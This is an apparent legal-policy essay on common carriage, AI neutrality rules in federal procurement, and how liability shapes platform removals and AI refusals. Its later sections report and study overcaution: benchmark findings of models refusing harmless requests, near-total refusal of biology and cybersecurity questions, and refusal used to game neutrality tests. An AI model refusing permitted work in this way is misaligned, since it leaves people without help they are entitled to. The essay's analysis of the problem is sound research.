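In 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed as moot a dispute over Donald Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter. In the same case, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that lawmakers could treat social media companies as common carriers. He thought they had all the traditional features of common carriers, including market power, openness to the public and special favours from government. If he was right, a law that took away their power to exclude speech might not violate the First Amendment.

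Florida and Texas passed such laws within months. Florida's law prohibited platforms from banning political candidates or making posts by or about them less prominent. Texas's HB 20 went further and forbade platforms to remove or demote anything because of the viewpoint it expressed. Both legislatures compared the platforms to common carriers in the laws themselves.

Candeub, whose article Thomas cited, argues that Section 230 gives platforms a carrier's immunity without a carrier's duties. He would keep the immunity for services that do not discriminate and let users decide what to block. He also argues that a duty not to discriminate protects companies from government pressure. Officials can pressure a platform that is free to remove whatever it likes, but they have no reason to ask a company to silence someone if the law forbids it to do so. The argument applies to AI developers too, since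 without such a duty an official who disliked a model's answers could press for quiet changes to a filter.

Bhagwat replies that a communications carrier must be indifferent to what it carries, and platforms are not. He finds it ironic that Florida and Texas called platforms carriers because they had been so far from indifferent. Yoo objects that the label shouldn't matter, since a legislature cannot remove a company's First Amendment rights by calling it a carrier. Thomas himself wrote in a 1996 cable television case that the label "has no real First Amendment consequences". Reid (2024) calls common carriage an "attractive nuisance" because it lets judges and politicians skip the hard question of when the government may interfere with a company's choices about speech.

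Volokh takes a position between these, and it is the most useful one for AI. He distinguishes three jobs that a platform does. Hosting means keeping a user's posts available to people who look for them, which resembles what telephone and parcel companies do. Recommending means choosing posts to show people who didn't ask for them, which resembles what newspapers do. Managing conversations includes removing spam and insults from the comments under someone else's post. He thinks a duty not to discriminate could be constitutional for hosting, but not for recommending. He is tentative even about hosting, partly because of the cost of lawsuits over proper removals.

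### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

Trade groups challenged both state laws. The Eleventh Circuit upheld most of an order blocking Florida's law and unanimously concluded that the platforms were not common carriers. The Fifth Circuit ruled for Texas, but only one of the three judges on the panel relied on common carriage. A second judge joined the rest of his opinion but not that part.

In July 2024 the Supreme Court vacated both rulings in *Moody v. NetChoice* and sent the cases back because neither appeals court had properly analysed the trade groups' claims, which challenged the laws in all their applications. The trial courts' orders blocking the laws stayed in place, according to *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* (Sieff, Kumar and Gossett, 2024).

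Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also gave the lower courts guidance on the platforms' main feeds. News/Media Alliance's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* reports that four other justices joined the opinion in full. Kagan wrote that a platform's choices about which messages to show give its feed "a particular expressive quality" and are a form of protected editorial control. FBT Gibbons' *Can States Control Your Social Media Scroll?* quotes her statement that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". This makes a viewpoint rule for curated feeds very hard to defend, though it leaves room for Volokh's argument about plain hosting.

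The Court did not decide how far the protection extends to automated choices. In a concurrence reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if people at a company decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects the removals even if nobody reviews each one, because the algorithm carries out a human choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that just gives each user whatever that user seems to like, or an AI tool that makes the decisions without human standards to follow. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the majority opinion narrowly, as protecting curation that enforces a platform's own content guidelines.

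An assistant could fall on either side of Barrett's line. OpenAI's published specification contains human decisions about how the model should treat contested subjects, so an answer that follows it looks like her first example. A political slant that the model absorbed from its training data, and that nobody at the company wanted, looks more like her second. A developer that writes detailed rules would therefore have a stronger constitutional defence than one that writes none. But those rules would also make the answer more clearly the developer's own, which would weaken its position under the reasoning of *Anderson v. TikTok*. *Moody* concerned choices among other people's posts, and Judge Conway's doubts in *Garcia* about whether a chatbot's output is speech remain unresolved.

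### Carriage at three layers

A duty to serve could apply to the computers that run a model, to the customers who use it, or to the answers it gives.

Cloud computing is the easiest case for common carriage, because the customer decides what to run on the processors it rents. Volokh wonders whether the law should impose common-carrier duties only on pure hosting companies such as Amazon Web Services, which stopped serving the social network Parler in 2021. Such a company could be required to rent processors to a politically unpopular AI developer. Relieving the company of liability for what the developer's model wrote would be reasonable, because anyone harmed by the output could still sue the developer.

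Access to a finished model through a programming interface is less simple, because the model generates the output. The developer could still have a duty to sell access to competing deployers on equal terms. The telephone business offers a precedent. In the early 1900s AT&T refused to connect its network to those of smaller companies, and many businesses needed two telephones. AT&T agreed to connect them in 1913 to settle an antitrust suit. In the blog post *LLMs Should Be Common Carriers*, Vryonis proposes something similar for the most advanced models. He argues that telephone companies recovered the cost of their networks by charging for access, but could not decide who made lawful calls or what others built on those networks.

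A common carriage duty could also cover whom a developer accepts as a customer. Volokh notes that Verizon can't cancel the Ku Klux Klan's recruiting number, even if it dislikes the Klan. A similar rule would stop a developer from closing someone's account because of their politics. Courts could apply it without much difficulty, because closing an account is a single decision with a reason behind it. Candeub compares such cases to employment discrimination claims, which courts hear all the time.

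Deciding what counts as a good reason is difficult. Fraud and unpaid bills clearly count, but a user who seems dangerous is a harder case, because the families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting say that OpenAI did too little about such a user. If courts applied the gambling cases strictly, a developer could not close an account on suspicion alone, and in the earlier example about seven in eight of the users a detector flagged were in no danger. A sensible rule would let the developer restrict a flagged user's account, but not close it, while someone investigates.

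The common carriage model fits AI answers badly. Callers supply their own messages, so a telephone company can treat them equally by delivering every message unchanged. An assistant receives only a request and has to write the answer itself. A duty not to discriminate doesn't settle what it should write, and any answer includes some facts and leaves out others. In Volokh's terms, writing an answer is even further from hosting than recommending is, because a recommendation feed selects from posts that other people have written.

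The immunity that common carriers receive in return for serving everyone suits AI assistants no better than the duty to serve does. Someone slandered by telephone can still sue the caller, but if an assistant invented the accusation, immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Immunity under Section 230 would have the same effect. Common carriage fits better when the user supplies the substance, such as a letter to translate, and a limited duty to translate or proofread lawful text regardless of its politics might well be workable.

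### The federal neutrality condition

No American statute requires AI assistants to answer everyone neutrally. The closest federal measure is a condition on government purchases, set by President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies must apply the order.

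The order contains two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a language model to answer factual questions truthfully and to indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The second exception makes this partly a disclosure rule. According to PolicyRisk, the order lets a vendor satisfy the neutrality principle by revealing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

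Vought's guidance applies to any language model that a federal agency buys. National security systems are exempt, though he encourages agencies to follow the principles there. Each vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask about system prompts, content filters and tests for political bias. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that, despite the order's title, the guidance reads more like ordinary contracting for high-risk purchases.

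The condition differs from common carriage because the vendor owes the duty only to the government and gets money instead of immunity. It also differs from the liability rules, because a member of the public who receives a slanted answer generally can't enforce a developer's contract with an agency. The condition is easier to defend under the First Amendment than HB 20 because developers can decline to sell on these terms and a government has to choose what it buys. The defence would be weaker if an agency used its purchases to control what a developer's model told everyone else.

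The order itself may not be neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma" but gives no right-wing example. Volokh argues that a law requiring viewpoint neutrality must itself be neutral between viewpoints. Vought's guidance omits the example when it states the principle.

### How agencies have applied it

The order was still in force in late 2026, but agencies have written quite different terms under it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, has the strictest neutrality language. By default a model may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", although a user can ask for a particular perspective. Vendors must test for bias and fix any they find at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment or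 stop using the model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, went further in one respect. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, stated that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, which was close to a real duty to answer. The draft also said it did not require vendors to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor would presumably have had to switch off an output filter based on its own policy, but a refusal the model had learned in training might have been allowed to remain.

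The draft appeared soon after a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the department had demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", and that the government then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The demand resembles a carrier's duty to accept any lawful message. But the customer here was the government, whereas common carriage developed to protect customers with much less bargaining power than the carrier.

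Vendors objected to the GSA's terms. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes complaints that the first draft set no objective standard for unbiased AI. A June version dropped a licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting in August, and some of the complaints were about the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

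The final clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops the ban on partisan judgments and instead requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend it at any time. The clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

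A day after the GSA's clause took effect, the Defense Department issued contract templates for the same two principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A developer that sells one model to several agencies must therefore meet the strictest wording or maintain separate configurations. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

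### Four neutral answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "Should my state require photo ID to vote?" An assistant could give at least four answers that someone would call neutral.

| Meaning of neutrality | Answer | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | The best arguments for and against, at equal length | It treats strong and weak evidence alike |
| Silence | A refusal, with a link to the election authority | The user learns nothing about the dispute |
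| Accuracy | Impersonation at polling stations is very rare, and several large studies found that ID laws had little effect on turnout | It undercuts a favourite argument of each side |
| Doing as the user asks | A question about which side the user wants, then a speech for that side | The speech's audience may not know what it leaves out |

The federal texts support more than one of these. The truth-seeking principle supports accuracy, the Energy Department's default rule supports balance, and the exception for users who request a perspective allows the speech. Silence is consistent with the neutrality principle, because a model that refuses every user does not favour any of them, though the GSA's March draft might have forbidden such refusals.

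Accuracy and balance can conflict. A campaign that blames widespread impersonation for its defeat has a viewpoint, and an accurate answer puts that viewpoint at a disadvantage. The Energy Department's clause requires factual answers and also forbids default answers that disadvantage any viewpoint, without stating which requirement prevails. The GSA's final wording mostly avoids the conflict by keeping the accuracy requirement and dropping most of the neutrality language. This seems better for factual questions, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should recommend the voter ID law, which depends partly on how someone weighs public confidence in elections against the trouble of getting an ID.

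Balance also requires deciding which positions to include. The assistant could describe only the two parties' positions, or add a third proposal, such as requiring ID but issuing it free to everyone. Whoever writes the alignment target has to make that decision, whereas a telephone company never does because it carries all three camps' speeches unchanged.

### Testing for neutrality

Both Vought and the Energy Department mention prompt-pair tests. An evaluator gives the model two requests that differ only in political position, such as a speech for photo ID and a speech against it, and compares the replies. The comparison can show whether the model helps one side more readily than the other, but not whether it makes up statistics for both.

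A developer can also improve its score on the test by making the model refuse more requests. Suppose the model receives 1,000 pairs of requests about local candidates and refuses 20 from one side and 60 from the other. The developer would get the same neutrality score whether it closed the gap by having the model answer 40 more requests from the second side or refuse 40 more from the first.

With the earlier invented figures, each refusal costs the developer 5 cents, so refusing 40 more requests would cost $2. Suppose the developer could instead start answering 40 requests it now refuses, each with a 1 in 500 chance of producing a libel, and that a libel costs a strictly liable developer $100 on average. Answering them would bring in $2 but add $8 in expected damages, a net loss of $6, so the developer would choose to refuse 40 more.

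A duty to serve reverses this. If a regulator's penalty raises the cost of each refusal to $1, as in the earlier example, refusing 40 more requests costs $40, while answering 40 more saves $40 and adds $8 in damages, for a net gain of $32. A neutrality rule without a duty to answer may therefore make an assistant refuse more requests without making it fairer. An agency could reduce the problem by counting refusals separately from differences between the two sides.

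### What the full bargain would reward

A developer with a carrier's duty and a carrier's protection would refuse very little. Suppose the duty makes each refusal cost $1, and the law limits damages to $5,000, so that an unlawful answer costs $5 on average. The threshold for refusing then rises to a 1 in 5 chance that the answer is unlawful. The assistant would answer the scam question, whose risk was 1 in 500, and many others with a much higher risk.

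The developer would also have less reason to check its answers. Under strict liability, a perfect check costing 2 cents was worth buying when the risk exceeded about 1 in 5,000. With damages this low, it is worth buying only above about 1 in 200, so the developer would answer the scam question without checking. Users would get more answers, but the magazine publisher would suffer more false accusations and recover less for each one. A legislature could avoid some of this by imposing the duty to serve without limiting damages, but developers would then have good reason to object that they had taken on the duty without getting the protection meant to come in exchange.

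Common carriage also encourages a developer to let users control its filters, because a filter the user switches on is not discrimination by the company. Candeub wants platforms to let people choose what to block, and a developer could likewise offer settings for profanity, sexual material or political opinion. The federal guidance encourages something similar for agencies by listing customisable instructions and filters among the controls they can ask about.

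User-set filters work well when the main risk is that users will read something they dislike. They don't protect other people or vulnerable users. A person who wants a convincing lie about the magazine publisher will turn off the accuracy filter, and a teenager in distress may turn off whatever interrupts the conversation. A developer would need some filters that users can't disable, and a carriage law would have to recognise those as reasonable discrimination.

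## What has been measured of liability's effect on filtering and refusal

If developers behave as the refusal threshold predicts, they should refuse more when the law makes them liable for bad answers and less when it protects them. Assistants are too new for there to have been many clear changes in the law that applies to them, so most of the evidence comes from platforms. Legislatures have changed platforms' liability several times, and researchers have studied what the platforms then removed.

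### Copyright notices

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright. Instead, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives hosts and search engines a safe harbour if they quickly remove material after a copyright owner complains. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined by hand a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests, made over six months and mostly sent to Google's web search. Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. In about 1 in 25, the page did not match the work it had allegedly copied.

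A second sample, from Google's image search, looked even worse, with 70% of requests raising serious questions. But one person had sent 53% of all the requests in the sample, and hers were probably all invalid. Excluding her requests, the share falls to about 36%.

These figures don't measure how Google responded to the complaints. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that Google was acting on 97.5% of requests at the time. If that rate applied to the web search sample, more than a quarter of the requests in it were both questionable and successful. Some of those removals were probably still correct, since a request that raises a fair use question can turn out to be justified. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the 30% figure does not describe takedowns in general, because the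 notices went mainly to Google. Google also helped to pay for the study, though Urban and colleagues write that it had no say in the methods or results.

Experimenters can avoid doubt about whether a complaint is valid by sending one that is plainly wrong. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then complained about it under another name. Seven of the ten took it down. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) describes this test in a survey of research on over-removal, written by someone who used to handle removals at Google. Another study in the survey, on Israeli websites, found less error. At least 88% of the genuine copyright requests concerned clear infringement, and only 5% concerned probably lawful material. The survey also warns that many of the researchers had a particular interest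 in free expression, and that much less research examines hosts that fail to remove unlawful material.

Urban and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen services and senders of notices. Most of the services received few notices and still had people read them. Those that received huge numbers had automated the work, and some had added filters that the statute doesn't require. The amount of filtering therefore depended a good deal on the number of notices, even though the same legal rule applied to all the services.

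### Germany's NetzDG

In 2018 Germany began to enforce the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove illegal content. For *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2024), Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz collected every tweet containing the word "refugee" and scored each with software that estimates how offensive people would find it. They then compared users whose earlier tweets were in the most toxic quarter with everyone else, before and after the law took effect. The toxicity of the first group's tweets fell by 19% of its earlier average.

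This is good evidence that the threat of fines changed what people could read. It is much weaker evidence about over-removal, because the researchers could see only the tweets that were still online. They couldn't tell whether a missing tweet had been illegal, or how many tweets people had decided not to write.

They also estimate that the law increased the number of people using the affected platforms by 8.1%. The refusal formula has no term for this increase. A platform that removes abuse may gain users the abuse had put off, so some removals can pay for themselves even without a fine.

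The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% were lawful. Many of these deletions may have had causes other than the law, since the people who run a page can delete comments too, and both companies forbid plenty of lawful abuse and spam. The great majority of deleted comments were also lawful in Sweden, which had no law with fines like those in Germany's NetzDG. To attribute the deletion of lawful comments to NetzDG, a researcher would need to show that the lawful share of deleted comments rose when the law was introduced.

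Earlier attempts to judge NetzDG had to rely largely on the platforms' own reports. Counter Extremism Project (2019) found that the law had not led to mass requests for takedowns, and that its effects fell between what its supporters and critics had predicted. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* concluded that the law might have made removals faster, but that the first reports contained too little information to be sure.

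### FOSTA and the closing of Craigslist's personals

Craigslist's response to FOSTA, the 2018 American law that created Section 230's exception for sex trafficking, is the clearest example of a service acting out of fear of liability. Congress passed the law on March 21. Two days later, more than two weeks before it took effect, Craigslist closed its American personal ads. The company told users it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. Many of those ads were lawful, but Craigslist didn't charge for them, so it lost little revenue by closing the whole section. Hamdani's model predicts the same choice for a host that earns nothing from each item it keeps.

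*The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law* (Olanrewaju, 2025), a report for the campaign group Fight for the Future, adds that Reddit deleted content pre-emptively and Google removed adult material from people's Drive accounts. The timing supports the group's view that these companies over-complied, but the report doesn't measure how much of the removed material was lawful.

The risk turned out to be small, at least in the first three years. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), an audit for Congress, found that federal prosecutors had used the new criminal provision once and that no court had awarded damages under it. The companies may have overestimated the danger, or they may have faced few cases because they had removed so much.

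*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) studied 153 American cities after Craigslist's personals and Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, closed in spring 2018. It compared cities that had relied heavily on the two sites with cities that had relied on them less, and found no effect on sex trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or murders of women. Sex advertising had nearly recovered within six months, and offshore sites accounted for about 75% of the growth.

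The study can't isolate the effect of liability, because the authorities seized Backpage after a money laundering indictment, not under FOSTA, and the seizure and the law came too close together for anyone to separate their effects, according to OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals*. Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, points out that the study also leaves out the law's effects on speech. Blunt and Wolf (2020) surveyed sex workers about these effects in *Erased*. According to the Daily Dot, 21% of respondents said they had lost access to safety resources they used to rely on, such as lists of violent clients. Such a survey can show what sort of lawful speech disappeared but can't measure how much was lost.

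### What the DSA's database can show

Under the DSA, platforms must send a statement of reasons to a public database whenever they restrict a user's content. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined all 630 million statements that the eight largest social networks sent in the second half of 2025. On Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok, more than 99.7% of the statements were for restrictions the platform had imposed on its own initiative under its own terms.

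Actions that cite only a platform's terms may still reflect the law's influence. LinkedIn and Pinterest cite their terms even when a post is also illegal. Snapchat, the only one of the eight to record both grounds systematically, marked 28.9% of its terms-based actions as also involving illegal content. A platform that fears liability has good reason to write terms covering whatever the law forbids, because it can enforce them without making a legal judgment about each post. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that most statements cite only a breach of terms, so they don't show why a platform adopted the term.

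The data are also unreliable. X's own report lists 388,095 actions in response to notices of illegal content, but Trujillo and colleagues found none of them in the database.

A change in moderation over time would be more informative than a total. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the June 2024 European Parliament elections, when the duty to reduce election risks was already in force. It found no meaningful change in how much the platforms removed or how quickly. The duty may have had no effect, or the platforms may have adjusted earlier. The researchers suspect that the database's structure could also have hidden a change.

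The database also records how platforms treat other people's AI-generated material. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counts 153 million statements about synthetic media up to April 2026, about 98% of them for actions platforms took on their own initiative. About 1.4 million, or just under 1%, involved a label. Platforms might not report labels that don't restrict the material, so the real number is probably higher. Still, nearly all of the reported actions made the material harder to find, without indicating to readers whether it was false.

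A platform can remove a lot of lawful material and still miss unlawful material. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025) found that illegal content typically stays up for a couple of weeks on most platforms, by which time removing it makes little difference to how many people see it. Counting only mistaken removals misses this second kind of error, for assistants as well as platforms.

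### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and having a person or another model judge whether each reply is a refusal. XSTest, the first dedicated benchmark, used 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. OR-Bench later used 80,000 prompts on 32 models and found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests. Both are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models they tested.

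*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 with 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or other protein from a tightly controlled microbe. Each model answered every prompt five times, and three AI judges from companies with no model in the main test classified the replies. The share of outright refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

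A model can have a high refusal rate without being good at spotting danger, so the researchers also used Youden's J, roughly the share of risky prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refused 90% of both would score zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts. Half of the 18 frontier models sometimes helped with a risky request while adding warnings, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

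The comparison most relevant to liability is between countries. Which company made a model predicted how often it refused, but the company's home jurisdiction did not. The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. American companies subject to the same national law behaved very differently from one another, so that law can't explain most of the variation. But the test has limited power because it included only one European model, and because these companies sell their models in many countries, which makes the location of a company's headquarters a poor measure of where someone could sue it.

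Pan and Xu found that refusals on Chinese politics differ sharply by the model's country of origin, but censorship rules explain that difference better than ordinary liability does.

### Recent models, by topic

Refusal rates for one developer's recent models vary widely by subject. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rarely refused harmless requests about matters covered by its usage policy, users' wellbeing or political bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. The model refused about 35% of the long tasks in another test, Agents' Last Exam.

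Anthropic reported in July that a later model, Claude Opus 5, had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But in September it said that Fable 5.1's filters would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution", though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

Anthropic's July report introduced a test of longer conversations about election integrity, a subject closer to the concerns of libel lawyers and DSA auditors. Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses than its predecessor, but this result alone doesn't show whether it also refused more often.

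Usage policies don't always match a model's behaviour, so counting their prohibitions can overstate what the model refuses. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI published a usage policy that prohibited tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. People online claimed that ChatGPT had stopped answering legal and medical questions, but OpenAI's head of health research replied that the rule was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

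For named people, the best-known evidence is still the short list of names that stopped ChatGPT from answering in 2024, but that list doesn't show how often it refuses questions about people in general. A proper test would involve asking the same question about a senator, a local builder and an invented person, then checking the answers for errors as well as refusals.

### Looking for a legal motive

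Craigslist announced why it closed its personals, but AI developers are seldom so direct about their reasons. OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes protection from legal harm in one of its goals, but it doesn't attribute particular refusals to that goal. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters are cautious because the model is more skilled at hacking. Legal advice to companies is normally confidential, so a lack of public statements about it is weak evidence that it had no influence.

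Court filings are more detailed, but they come from parties trying to win a case. Neither Google's objections in Munich nor OpenAI's evidence of care in *Walters* shows how either company would have built its product under a different liability rule.

Terms of service are clearer evidence that lawyers shape the product, but they do not show that lawyers shape refusals. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use output about a person for decisions that have a legal or material effect on that person, such as hiring or lending. This moves some responsibility to the customer while the assistant still answers. A developer that can protect itself by contract has less need to refuse, at least when the person likely to sue is its customer.

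Insurers have started to treat generated output as a separate risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability insurance. One version excludes only "personal and advertising injury", the part of a policy that normally covers libel. A small deployer with that exclusion would have to pay for AI-generated libel out of its own funds, so it might well ask for a stricter filter. But the clauses show only what insurers prefer not to cover. Lower premiums for assistants that check their sources, or policies that require a particular filter, would be better evidence of an effect on design.

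### Other reasons to refuse

Liability is only one possible cause of a refusal, and each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Cause | When refusals should change | Which requests it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | When a law or ruling changes the cost of an answer | Those the rule covers, mainly where it applies |
| Publicity | After an embarrassing news story | Those resembling the story, in every country |
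| Safety policy | When a model gains a dangerous ability | Weapons, hacking and similar subjects |
| Training error | When the developer retrains the model | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |

The biology and hacking refusals are most consistent with safety policy. Almost all of the Anthropic refusals in *RefusalBench* fell under the same safety reason, which led Weidener and colleagues to suspect that they came from a few standard responses built into the service rather than case-by-case decisions by the model. Fable 5 also passed some blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Passing them on makes sense if the concern is the newer model's greater knowledge, but it would do little to prevent libel, because an older model is no less likely to make false statements about a magazine publisher.

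A refusal to explain how to kill a computer program is almost certainly a training error, since nobody could sue over the answer. Liability is a more plausible explanation for ChatGPT's refusal to output certain people's names, although OpenAI cited privacy. The safety changes that followed the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths could be a response to liability, publicity or both, because the press also covered the suits.

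Platforms also restrict speech for reasons other than liability. *Facts and Where to Find Them*, a review of research on moderation, observes that companies ban lawful speech because of their own moral views, social norms or business plans. Platforms are also subject to the rules of companies they depend on. McRae (2025), in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, found that a 2022 revision of Google's app store rules, which required stricter removal of violent threats and misinformation, changed discussion on social media platforms that depended on the store. An assistant distributed through an app store could face the same pressure without any change in the law.

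Training data might help separate these causes. Earlier research, summarised by Weidener and colleagues, sorted the refusals in public training sets into 16 categories and distinguished cases where the model can't help from cases where it shouldn't. The mix of refusals in the data was closely related to how the finished models behaved. If a developer disclosed how many of its training examples involved accusations against real people, and when it added them, outsiders could compare those dates with the dates of court rulings.

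### How far the platform evidence carries over

A developer usually loses more by refusing a request than a host loses by deleting a post, so the platform studies probably overstate how much an assistant would refuse under the same rule. NetzDG's effect on the number of users widens this gap, because removing an abusive post can make a network more pleasant for many other people, whereas refusing one person's question doesn't improve the assistant for anyone else.

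The copyright evidence is most useful for understanding what happens after a complaint. A developer with thousands of complaints about false answers would be in much the same position as a search engine with millions of takedown notices, and adding a name filter takes about as little effort as removing a link. The Dutch test could be repeated almost unchanged on AI assistants. A researcher could invent a person, publish a harmless page about him, complain to several developers that a true statement on the page was false, and see which assistants stopped repeating it.

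FOSTA is a better guide to how a developer would treat subjects that earn it little. Craigslist dropped all personal ads rather than try to sort the lawful from the unlawful. A developer might likewise drop all questions about private individuals if they brought in less than the cost of checking them. It would be unlikely to drop programming or medicine, which attract too many customers.

### A study that could isolate the law's effect

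The EU's new product liability rules offer a good opportunity to test whether liability causes refusals, because they take effect on December 9, 2026, and cover physical injury but not damage to reputation. If it does, assistants in the EU should become more cautious in answering questions about medication, but not questions about whether a company is honest.

A researcher could ask the same assistants lawful questions of both kinds, in German, while connecting from Germany and from Switzerland, which is outside the EU. The researcher would ask them before the rules apply and again after each developer releases its first new model under the rules, since assistants already on the market stay under the old rules until they change substantially. Judges who didn't know the country or date would classify the replies as full answers, partial answers or refusals, and check the full answers for mistakes.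 The set should also include some requests that an assistant should refuse. Suppose the refusal rates were as follows.

| Questions | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | Germany | 4% | 7% |
| Medication | Switzerland | 4% | 5% |
| Companies | Germany | 10% | 11% |
| Companies | Switzerland | 10% | 11% |

Refusals about medication rose by 3 percentage points in Germany and 1 in Switzerland, while refusals about companies rose by 1 point in both countries. Subtracting the difference between countries for companies (zero) from the difference for medication (2 points) gives an estimated effect of the law of 2 points. A new model that was more cautious everywhere would not produce this result, and neither would a general change in how assistants treat German users. McRae's study of the app store rule used the same kind of triple comparison.

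To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the researcher would need about 11,000 independent answers for each of the eight percentages, or nearly 90,000 altogether. Repeating a few questions thousands of times wouldn't be enough, because replies to the same question tend to resemble each other.

The study could still miss a real effect. If a developer gave all its customers the most cautious version, refusals would rise equally in both countries and the estimate would be zero. Comparing developers that earn a lot in the EU with those that earn little there would help. Developers may also have changed their products before the rules applied, as Craigslist did in 2018, so answers from the last week before December 9 could already include part of the effect. The researcher should also test older models that are still available and search for saved answers from before the EU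 adopted the directive in 2024.
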